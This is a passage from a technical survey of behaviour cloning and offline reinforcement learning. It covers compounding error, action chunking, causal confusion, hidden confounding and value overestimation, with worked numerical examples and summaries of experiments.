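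The bound applies to policies that are smooth, react only to the current state, and add at most the same random noise in every state. A policy free of any one of these restrictions can succeed on the systems used to prove the bound. Suppose the new x is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, and the learner knows ρ > 1 but not the sign. A policy that obeys all three restrictions fails for one of the signs. A policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings x to zero within two steps, whichever sign is correct. So does a policy that infers the sign from how x responded to its last action. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss also works eventually, although each wrong choice makes x grow by a factor of 2ρ.

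These policies are tailored to the example, but they may help explain why *diffusion policies* succeed. Diffusion policies are networks that turn random noise into an action and can respond to the same state in several distinct ways. Researchers usually justify using them on the grounds that human behaviour varies. In the simulations, however, they beat ordinary BC even though the expert always took the same action in a given state.

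Rounding actions to a finite set makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that log-loss BC can still succeed if the dynamics are stable and the expert is smooth. This does not contradict the lower bound for smooth policies, because a policy that jumps between rounded actions is not smooth.

Better data can also remove the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's states spread smoothly in every direction and the expert can stabilise the system, the loss of a smooth BC policy grows at most in proportion to H for a given training error. In the two-system example, such data would include cases where x is not 0, which reveal how the expert responds to x.

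If the dynamics are unstable without the expert, the worst-case error grows like 2ᴴ with the horizon H for every method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs, whatever its policy class and even if it has memory. To avoid this, the learner needs data from interaction or from an expert who demonstrates recoveries. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a physical example, the control of an unstable plasma, where BC's errors grow exponentially along the unstable directions. Training on the states that the learner reaches reduces this to polynomial growth in H.

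### Action chunking

Robot learning relies heavily on *action chunking*, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before it observes again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable open-loop.

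The car shows how. Suppose that the policy still steers the wrong way, but expects the offset to halve each step and so plans the actions 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. The car's own tendency to return to the centre now has time to work before the policy reacts again:

| Actions per chunk | Offset multiplied by, per chunk | 0.1 mm offset after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.4 m |
| 2 | 1.09 | 7 mm |
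| 4 | 0.95 | 0.03 mm |
| 10 | 0.52 | under 0.001 mm |

In the general theorem, the deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. The bound only requires chunks longer than a threshold that depends on the logarithm of the system's constants. The policy must also be stable under its own implicit model of the dynamics, even if that model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this stability rather than enforce it. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action gives no protection.

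Their measurements agree with the theory. In Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the length of the predicted chunk mattered much less. The policy outputs target positions, and a low-level controller steers the arm towards them. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

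It is less clear whether robot arms are this stable. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracked the deviation for up to 24 steps. In most states, the trend was too weak or noisy to classify. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. However, the growth was mild. The median rates in two simpler tasks correspond to increases of about 24% and 43% over 24 steps, and they should not be extrapolated to a whole task because most of the growth came early. Chunking evidently helps in some tasks where the theorem's stability condition does not hold everywhere.

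### Adding noise to the expert's actions

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues analyse a change to the data instead. During some of the demonstrations, a computer adds random noise to the expert's actions before carrying them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the data include those corrections. In the car example, the noise would move x away from 0, and the data would then show that the expert steers −0.4x.

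The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where disturbances grow most, so the records contain the most information where the learner's errors would be most dangerous. The noise therefore does not have to explore every direction equally. If the expert can stabilise the system, and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the bound on the squared deviation grows only linearly with H for a given training error.

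When Zhang and colleagues recorded the noisy actions in HalfCheetah instead of the intended ones, performance collapsed. Their theory requires some demonstrations without noise, because the noise shifts the average trajectory. In the experiment, though, the proportion hardly mattered once there were enough noisy runs. With the right settings, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger's repeated queries to the expert. The noise has to be fairly large to work well, which may be unacceptable for a robot doing delicate work.

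### Other reasons why chunking helps

Compounding error is one explanation for the success of chunking. Another is that human demonstrators are often *non-Markovian*, which means that their actions depend on more than the current state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes people who pause at a drawer handle before they pull. A policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has waited. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows.

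Lazzati and colleagues used *delayed* policies to distinguish between some of the explanations for why chunking helps. These policies choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that used the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time, a chunked policy 89.2% and a delayed one 94.0%. So the benefit of chunking on these tasks doesn't come from making fewer decisions. Older observations contain less of the learner's accumulated error, and the worst-case bound for chunks of k actions also applies to a delay of k steps. But on Tool Hang the delayed policy succeeded only 51.6% of the time, against 75.2% for the chunked one. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised this to 71.8%, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging several different policies.

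In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied the expert that policies learned from. In four simulated tasks, policies that saw only the last two frames did best with chunks of several actions when the experts were people, but did best replanning after every action when the experts were programs that used only information available to the policy. When Zeng and colleagues gave the program in a furniture assembly task hidden habits, such as pauses of varying length, longer chunks became useful again.

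Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error in the same assembly task. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the program without hidden habits did best with chunks of four actions, as Zhang and colleagues' theory would suggest. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of expert corrections shifted it slightly for the policy trained on the program without hidden habits and not noticeably for the other. This is good evidence that compounding error is the smaller factor in this task once data are ample, but Zeng and colleagues did not repeat these tests in the other tasks.

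The cause of the benefit from action chunks on Tool Hang remains in dispute. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit there even with a deterministic expert that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small, or that discarding the expert's failures, about 30% of its runs, made the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian. If the dataset was too small, compounding error would still be the cause.

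If missing history is the main problem, giving the policy more frames should make long chunks unnecessary. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six at a time. In another test, a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. The best two-frame policy, with chunks of eight actions, succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, and an eight-frame policy with chunks of two succeeded in 18 of 20. Twenty trials are too few to establish that the eight-frame policy is better, but it did at least as well while reacting four times as often.

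## When the records hide why an action was taken

A driver brakes because a child is standing at the kerb, and a doctor withholds a drug because the patient looks well. If the camera missed the child, or nobody noted how the patient looked, more records of the same kind will not show why they acted. Recording extra inputs to avoid such gaps can make a cloned policy worse, although extra frames did not harm the pill-tipping robot.

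### Braking because the brake light is on

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two cloned drivers. One learns from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both policies fit the records well, but on the road the first one brakes only when the light is already on. It has learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause, an error known as *causal confusion*.

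To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they drew it on the screen as a small symbol. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it, although every policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policy given the symbol had lower held-out loss but played worse.

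They also cite another team's experiment in the driving game GTA V. Giving a policy the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out data, but the distance driven fell by 46% and collisions roughly doubled.

### Latching

A policy can match most of the recorded actions just by copying the previous one. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action then agrees with 98% of the recorded decisions. But if it starts out not braking, it never brakes. Researchers call this *latching*, or the copycat problem. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the related inertia problem, in which a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped.

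Removing a misleading input may not help, because other inputs can carry the same information. When the drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) was not given the last command, it relied on the measured velocity instead. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes an adversarial training method that reduced copying in six control tasks but helped little when the inputs were images.

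De Haan and colleagues address this by training one network that can act on any subset of the inputs and then finding out which subset works. In the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the previous action as irrelevant and recover most of the lost reward. Asking the expert instead of running the policy also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

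In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. The learner in de Haan and colleagues' tests could see everything that influenced the expert, so unlimited data covering every state would show how the expert responds to each one. In the braking example, a million recorded decisions include about 20,000 switches, and each shows the driver reacting to something other than the previous action. On this view, latching is ordinary covariate shift made worse by feedback, since the policy's mistake becomes its next input. The underlying cause is too little data or a policy class that does not contain the expert.

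Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the table, C is the largest ratio, across states, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, whereas C* compares the optimal policy with the data. As before, u is recoverability and ε is the mistake rate in states the expert visits.

| Regime | Expert in the policy class | Expert visits the learner's states | Bound on BC's gap to the expert, with unlimited data |
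|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | 0 |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, so C is finite | the smaller of C·u·H·ε and H²ε |
| Hard | no | no | H²ε |

With H = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, the Goldilocks bound is 0.5 and the hard one is 10. In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can replace further help from the expert. Running the learner in the simulator shows which states it visits, and training then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the weights are accurate, this removes the factor C. In the hard regime, the learner visits some states that no demonstration covers, and reweighting cannot correct for those.

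Spencer and colleagues found that most standard benchmarks are easy. With 25 demonstrations, behaviour cloning (BC) scored 5,349 in Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496. They also report that BC did reasonably well on de Haan and colleagues' tasks with better optimisation and a different network.

Tests on real robots in *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) support the view that data are the bottleneck. The four tasks all required memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Adding past frames lowered the success rate in two of them, from 11.1% to zero in the drawer search and from 40% to 25% in a task with marshmallows. In a simulated task where the robot had to enter a password, the researchers trained its network to output how many buttons it had already pressed. This count became more accurate on the expert's runs, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs.

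Mark and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. They replace the full history with a few key frames that a vision-language model picks out, such as the moment a drawer opens. Average success rose from 12.8% to 53.6%. In a mug-swapping task, the policy with full history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would predict.

Some policies copy their past actions, but Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often use past actions too little. Their method trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, and it reached 31.8% in Mark and colleagues' real-robot tests.

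### Observing an action and choosing it

Spencer and colleagues agree that unlimited data would not save BC if the expert could see something the learner cannot. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can therefore be certain that the prize is there:

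P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = 1.

A learner without this knowledge has to pick a box at random. If it picks box 1 and treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it also becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. But its choice had nothing to do with where the prize was, so the correct probability is still ½. Causal inference marks a chosen action with the *do-operator*:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½.

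The error persists over many steps. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner pulls a machine at random and wins nothing. That loss should reduce the machine's probability of being the best from 20% to 7.7%. But if the learner treats its own pull as the expert's choice, the pull multiplies the odds of this machine over any other being the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the loss only divides them by 3. The probability therefore rises to 33%, and it rises again with each further loss on that machine.

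Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each kind of reasoning. Learners that treated their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two runs, while those that treated them as interventions were mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three. More demonstrations would not help the first kind of learner, because they would only confirm the factor of 6. An expert helps by saying what to do after the *learner's* pulls, which carry no information about the best machine.

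Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar problem for 2,000 pulls at many noise levels. In some settings the cloned learner repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right only one time in five. Learners that accounted for having chosen the earlier actions themselves matched the expert wherever the feedback was at all informative. Cloning succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, which fits the arithmetic above, since a careless expert's pull is weaker evidence.

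In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, adding five steps of history made behaviour cloning worse but did not make DAgger worse. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for interactive learning holds only if early mistakes can be repaired and the history eventually reveals the hidden cause. If the history never reveals it, the learner cannot match the expert however much it practises.

### How a hidden cause biases values

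Offline RL has rewards to learn from, but a hidden cause can distort those too. Suppose doctors treat most of their severe patients and few of their mild ones:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 patients, 50% survive | 10 patients, 40% survive |
| Mild | 10 patients, 95% survive | 90 patients, 90% survive |
| Severity not recorded | 100 patients, 54.5% survive | 100 patients, 85% survive |

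Treatment helps both groups. If everybody received it, (50 + 95)/2 = 72.5% would survive, and if nobody did, (40 + 90)/2 = 65% would. But without a record of severity, treatment appears to reduce survival, because most of the treated patients were severely ill. With a reward of 1 for survival, Q-learning gives "treat" a value of 0.545, which is 0.18 too low, and "do not treat" a value of 0.85, which is 0.20 too high.

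The resulting policy treats nobody, so 65% survive. BC, which also has no data on severity, treats half the patients at random, and 68.75% survive. Under the doctors, 69.75% survived. Here, using the rewards produces a worse policy than copying the doctors.

The estimates describe the recorded patients exactly, so the bias does not come from taking a maximum over noisy values. Pessimism about thinly covered actions would not correct the ranking, because both actions are common and C* is only 2. More records would not help either. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) points out that different worlds can produce identical data. In this example, the records would be the same if treatment really reduced survival from 85% to 54.5%. A hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome is called a *confounder*.

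*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the same bias in Pong. A skilled player aims for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that cannot see the opponent overrates centre shots. In hospitals, doctors may withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) warns that policies learned from incomplete records may also withdraw treatment from patients who should receive it.

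### Recording the cause or intervening

If the records include severity, averaging survival over the two groups in their true proportions gives the correct 72.5% and 65%. The records do not always have to include every cause. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test called the imitation backdoor condition, which checks whether the recorded variables are enough to imitate the expert, but it requires a correct diagram of what causes what.

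Pace and colleagues measured how much missing variables worsen a policy's performance, using records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. They deleted up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnosis, before training, then used the deleted variables to estimate how well each policy would perform. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method, lowers the estimated values of actions that are poorly supported by the data.

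| Estimated score | Nothing deleted | All 14 variables deleted |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| CQL | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| CQL with confounding penalty | 67.6 | 62.2 |

CQL loses its advantage over BC when the variables are missing. To reduce this loss, Pace and colleagues propose a penalty. They train several models that explain the records with different hidden variables, and lower the value of an action where the models disagree. The penalty recovers about a third of the score that CQL loses, so recording the variables helps considerably more. The scores are estimates rather than outcomes of real treatment, and the original records probably have hidden causes too.

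Intervening works even when nobody knows the hidden cause. If a coin toss decides who receives treatment, then on average both groups contain the same mix of severe and mild patients, and their survival rates are 72.5% and 65%. Asking the doctors what they would do fixes latching but not this bias, because their answers don't show how an untreated patient would have fared under treatment.

When experiments are impossible, some records contain variables that can serve as a substitute. Liao and colleagues use *instruments*, which affect the outcome only by affecting the action, and *proxies*, which reflect the hidden cause. A doctor's general readiness to treat could be an instrument if patients were assigned to doctors at random. Their method can combine instruments and proxies from several datasets, and it did well in numerical experiments, but its guarantees depend on assumptions that cannot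 be fully confirmed from the data.

### Bounding the bias

Without such clues, a learner can still work out how wrong its estimates might be. Half the patients went untreated, and 85% of them survived. The other half's survival rate without treatment is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 100%. If nobody were treated, then, between 42.5% and 92.5% of all patients would survive. By the same reasoning, between 27.25% and 77.25% would survive if everybody were treated. Each range contains the true survival rate for that action, but the ranges overlap too much for the learner to tell which action is better.

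Narrower ranges require an assumption about how strong the confounding is. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, called sensitivity analysis, and advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow. That is safe only if the assumption is right. Suppose a hospital assumes that, given the same care, survival in the two groups would differ by at most 10 points. The ranges become 80% to 90% for treating nobody and 49.5% to 59.5% for treating everybody. They are narrow and don't overlap, but neither contains the true survival rate, because the groups really differ by 40 points without treatment and 36 with it. Assuming a limit of 40 points gives ranges that contain the true rates, but they overlap again.

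Li and colleagues build the assumption-free lower bound into Q-learning. When the demonstrator's action differs from the one being valued, the target uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. The agent then picks the action with the highest lower bound, which for the patients would still be "do not treat", at 42.5% against 27.25% for treating. The policy does at least as well as its lower bound, but it is not the best policy.

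In twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden from the learner, the method averaged 104% of the demonstrator's score, on a scale where random play is zero. Standard deep Q-learning from the same demonstrator reached 10%. However, Li and colleagues hid areas that a good player can manage without, such as the scoreboard and the opponent in Pong. The lower bound also penalises every action that the demonstrator rarely took, which can help even when nothing is hidden. The main comparison omits ordinary pessimistic methods such as CQL, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from handling the hidden cause.

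## Why value estimates come out too high

A hidden cause can push a value estimate up or down. Q-learning also has an upward bias of its own, even without hidden causes. This bias has three sources: Q-learning takes the maximum of estimates that contain errors, it trains on its own earlier estimates (bootstrapping), and offline it compares actions for which it has no data. The first two also affect agents that learn by trial and error, and researchers studied them there first.

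### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the larger of the two is +1 unless both errors are negative, which happens one time in four. The larger estimate is therefore ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.5 on average.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this happens in every Q-learning target, because the target contains a maximum over a′. If n actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. That can never exceed ε. Normally distributed errors have no such ceiling, and with a standard deviation of 1 the excess keeps rising with the number of actions:

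| Number of actions, all worth 0 | Expected maximum of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overestimate is largest when the actions' true values are equal. Thrun and Schwartz show that it vanishes when the best action is so far ahead that its range of error doesn't overlap with the second best's. They expected a large bias in navigation, where many small movements lead to similarly good places, and a smaller one in board games, where few moves are good. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper of that name that it weakens as the true values move apart. With two actions and errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen action's estimate is 0.56 too high on average if the actions are equally good, 0.44 if one is better by 1, and 0.06 if it is better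 by 3.

The largest estimate can be too high even if the errors aren't independent or random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C. The largest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this bound is ⅓, reached when nine estimates are ⅓ too high and one is 3 too low. They also fitted a curve for each of ten actions to noise-free values, leaving a different gap in each action's samples. The highest of the ten curves was still above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sample but strayed further in the gaps, and the overestimation got worse. Neural networks are also very flexible, so they could have the same problem.

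### How bootstrapping multiplies the bias

Take a task that never pays any reward, so that every action in every state is worth 0. There are ten actions per state, the discount γ is 0.99, and each round of updates adds fresh errors of standard deviation 1. In the first round the maximum is 1.54 too high on average, which makes the target 0.99 × 1.54 ≈ 1.52 too high. In the second round the estimates start 1.52 too high and the maximum adds another 1.54, so the bias becomes 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) ≈ 3.03. It stops growing when the bias b satisfies

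b = 0.99 × (b + 1.54),

which gives b = 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, or about 152. Half of that has built up after 69 rounds. With a discount of 0.9 the bias would level off at about 14. Errors without an upward bias would partly cancel over the steps instead of adding up like this.

The figure of 152 illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any real task. The bias could be smaller because actions are seldom all equally good, and because similar actions share most of a network's parameters, so their errors are alike and taking the maximum over ten of them adds less bias. Errors that come from random outcomes also shrink with data. With a hundred times as many records of every action, their standard deviation would fall to 0.1 and the bias to about 15. But the bias could also be larger, because a network's errors can have a standard deviation above 1 or an average above zero. Errors can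 also persist between rounds, in which case the same overestimate enters the target each time.

Even a bias of 152 would do no harm if it were the same for every action in every state, because the ranking would not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues make this point and add that in practice the errors are uneven, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. In an example from Thrun and Schwartz, a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. It has five actions and estimates with errors of up to 0.1 either way, so the maximum can be 0.067 too high on average. With a discount of 0.95, the action one step before the last should be worth 0.95, but its estimate averages 0.95 × 1.067 ≈ 1.013, more than the 1 for reaching the goal. In this worst case, any discount above 1/1.067 ≈ 0.94 puts the values in the wrong order.

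Their results with a simulated robot, which had to drive around an obstacle, were much as the calculation suggests. With the best function approximator they tried, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With another, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, found that Q-learning overestimates values in roulette even when no data are missing. The player chooses between walking away, which is worth nothing, and 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action at a discount of 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the values were still around $9.60. Q-learning provably reaches the right values eventually, but early overestimates had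 entered the targets, and each new update changed the estimate less than the one before. By a rough calculation, halving the estimates of about $22.65 would take several hundred thousand times as many updates.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy separates choosing an action from valuing it. The learner keeps two Q-functions, A and B, and trains them on separate samples. To update A, it finds the action with the highest value under A in the next state, but uses B's value for that action in the target. In the example with errors of +1 and −1, the learner still chooses the action with the higher error in A. B's error for that action is independent of A's, so it averages zero, and so does the target. On roulette, the method came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning did.

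Double Q-learning can instead underestimate values. If two actions are truly worth 1 and 0 and the errors have standard deviation 1, it picks the worse action 24% of the time, and the target averages 0.76 when it should be 1. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists, so no other formula can remove the bias altogether.

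Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network that had learned to play Atari games from the screen. They compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted return that its best learned policy actually earned. The estimates were consistently too high in the six games they show. In two of these they became extremely high, and the scores fell when this happened. DQN overestimated even though the games are deterministic and the network is flexible, which should both make accurate estimates easier. Their Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and values it with an older copy. Its estimates were much closer to the actual returns, and it scored much higher in several games, which is good evidence that overestimation had been hurting DQN's performance. However, the older copy shares many of the current network's errors, and *Deep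 Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial fix for overestimation.

All these agents could keep gathering data. An agent that overrates an action will try it, and the disappointing outcome pulls the estimate down.

### Actions the records never show

An offline learner cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action and observing the result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values that a learner assigns to state-action pairs outside its data. They trace it to three related causes. The pair may be missing from the data. If outcomes are random, a few recorded transitions may misrepresent the true probabilities. Training also weights each pair by how often it occurs in the log, which may be very different from how often the new policy would use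 it.

If values are stored in a lookup table, a state-action pair missing from the log keeps its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning then finds the optimal values for an imaginary task in which any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives its initial value as the reward. Unrecorded actions therefore look worse than recorded ones if every entry starts at 0 and all rewards are positive, but they may look better than any recorded action if every entry starts at 1,000.

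A function approximator estimates the value of state-action pairs missing from the log by using similar pairs that were recorded. In one example with two states and two actions, action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and all other rewards are 0. The best policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second, which leads back to the first. The log contains only these two transitions. Suppose a method values each action from its recorded examples in similar states. It has only one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With a discount of 0.99, it values action 1 at 50.3 and action 0 at 49.7, which is correct for the two recorded pairs. But it therefore also prefers action 1 in the second state, where that action gives no reward.

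This example has no noise, and C* is 1 because the data match the optimal policy exactly. The error causes harm only at policy extraction, because this method leaves unrecorded actions out of its targets. A method that included them would calculate the value of action 1 as 1 plus 0.99 times itself, which gives 100, about twice the true value.

Overestimation can be worse when a network extrapolates a trend. Suppose every step of a drive gives a reward of 1, so that no true value can exceed 100 at a discount of 0.99, and every recorded driver used half throttle. Suppose also that the network makes value proportional to throttle. Its highest estimate is then at full throttle, and is twice its estimate at half throttle. If q is the current estimate for half throttle, the next target is 1 + 0.99 × 2q. Starting from 0, the estimate for half throttle passes 100 in the seventh round, reaches about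 940 in the tenth and about 875,000 in the twentieth.

The recorded action's value has grown far too large, even though the log contains its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes this as an error that spreads backwards and corrupts other estimates. *SMAC* (2026) adds that the inflated values then lead the policy to choose bad unrecorded actions more often, and those choices are used to compute the next targets.

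Double Q-learning does little to prevent overestimation here. Its second estimate helps if its errors are independent of the first estimate's, but two networks trained on half-throttle driving may well extrapolate the same trend and so make similar errors.

### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested how much this matters in practice with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a method for continuous actions that trains a Q-function together with a second network that outputs highly rated actions. In each test, one DDPG agent collected the data and another learned from them without acting:

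| Condition | Data | Value estimates of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | everything the first agent did in a million steps of training, with large random noise added to its actions | highly unstable |
| Concurrent | the first agent's experience as it learned, with less noise; both agents trained on the same records at the same time | diverged |
| Imitation | a million steps from an expert, a fully trained DDPG agent | diverged rapidly |

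To get true values for comparison, the researchers took 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the second agent's current policy from each until the episode ended, and added up the discounted rewards. They repeated every condition with five random seeds.

In all three conditions, the second agent performed significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data. Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, because the second agent also did worse in the final-buffer condition, where noise was used to make the data diverse. In the imitation condition, the agent had only good examples, but it soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because their extrapolated values were higher.

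The concurrent condition is the most informative. Both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same records, but the second did worse in every run, while the first agent's value estimates stayed stable. So the quality of the records cannot explain the gap. The agents differed in their starting parameters, and only the first could try the actions it overrated. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that even the small mismatch between the two agents' initial policies is enough to cause extrapolation error.

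A further test, using batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), supports this diagnosis. BCQ considers only actions that resemble recorded ones, plus a small adjustment. Allowing larger adjustments on the expert's data made the values less stable and lowered performance. Plain DDPG did learn well from only 5,000 random steps on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Those steps were enough to cover the problems' small spaces of states and actions.

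DDPG without safeguards is now of historical interest as an offline method. According to *SMAC*, most offline methods keep the policy's actions close to the data, keep unseen actions out of the targets, or lower the values of unseen actions. The underlying problem is still current, though. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) starts from the same account, in which unseen actions inflate the targets.

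### More data of the same kind

Value overestimation can persist even when the learner has more training data. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the problem came from having too few examples, a common reason for a learner to do well on its training data and badly afterwards. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained SAC, another method with a Q-function and a policy network, on expert datasets of different sizes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the Q-values were enormous, and more data did not close the gap.

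Their explanation starts from how the error moves. In each round, the error at a state-action pair is at most

new fitting error + γ × largest expected error among the next actions.

Training reduces the fitting error only for state-action pairs in the log. More records from the same expert average out random noise in the outcomes, but they do not add the missing pairs. Kumar and colleagues mapped the errors in a small grid world and found that ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from rarely recorded squares to well-recorded ones.

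Expert data is hard to learn from with plain Q-learning, even though C* is at or near 1, because the algorithm also searches among all the actions missing from the data. A cautious method can take advantage of the good coverage.

The failure also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) recorded ten million steps of Atari play by a single, partly trained DQN agent. Many of the methods they trained on this data did worse than the agent. Agarwal and colleagues had reported that standard methods could learn about as well offline as online from 50 million steps of Atari play. Their data came from an agent's whole training history, so it included many successive policies. This suggests that variety helps more than volume, but the comparison can't establish it because the second dataset was also five times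 larger.

### Policies at the edge of the action range

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured where the highest-valued action lies in four standard datasets: the hopping robot, a robot hand that turns a pen, and a four-legged robot in a small and a very large maze. The researchers trained a Q-function using only recorded actions in the targets, then searched for the action with the highest value in each state and measured its size as a share of the largest possible action.

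| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The recorded actions are moderate, but the actions with the highest estimated values are close to the robot's limits. The training targets used no unrecorded actions, so bootstrapping from them cannot be the cause. Extrapolation alone is enough to lead the policy to those extreme actions.

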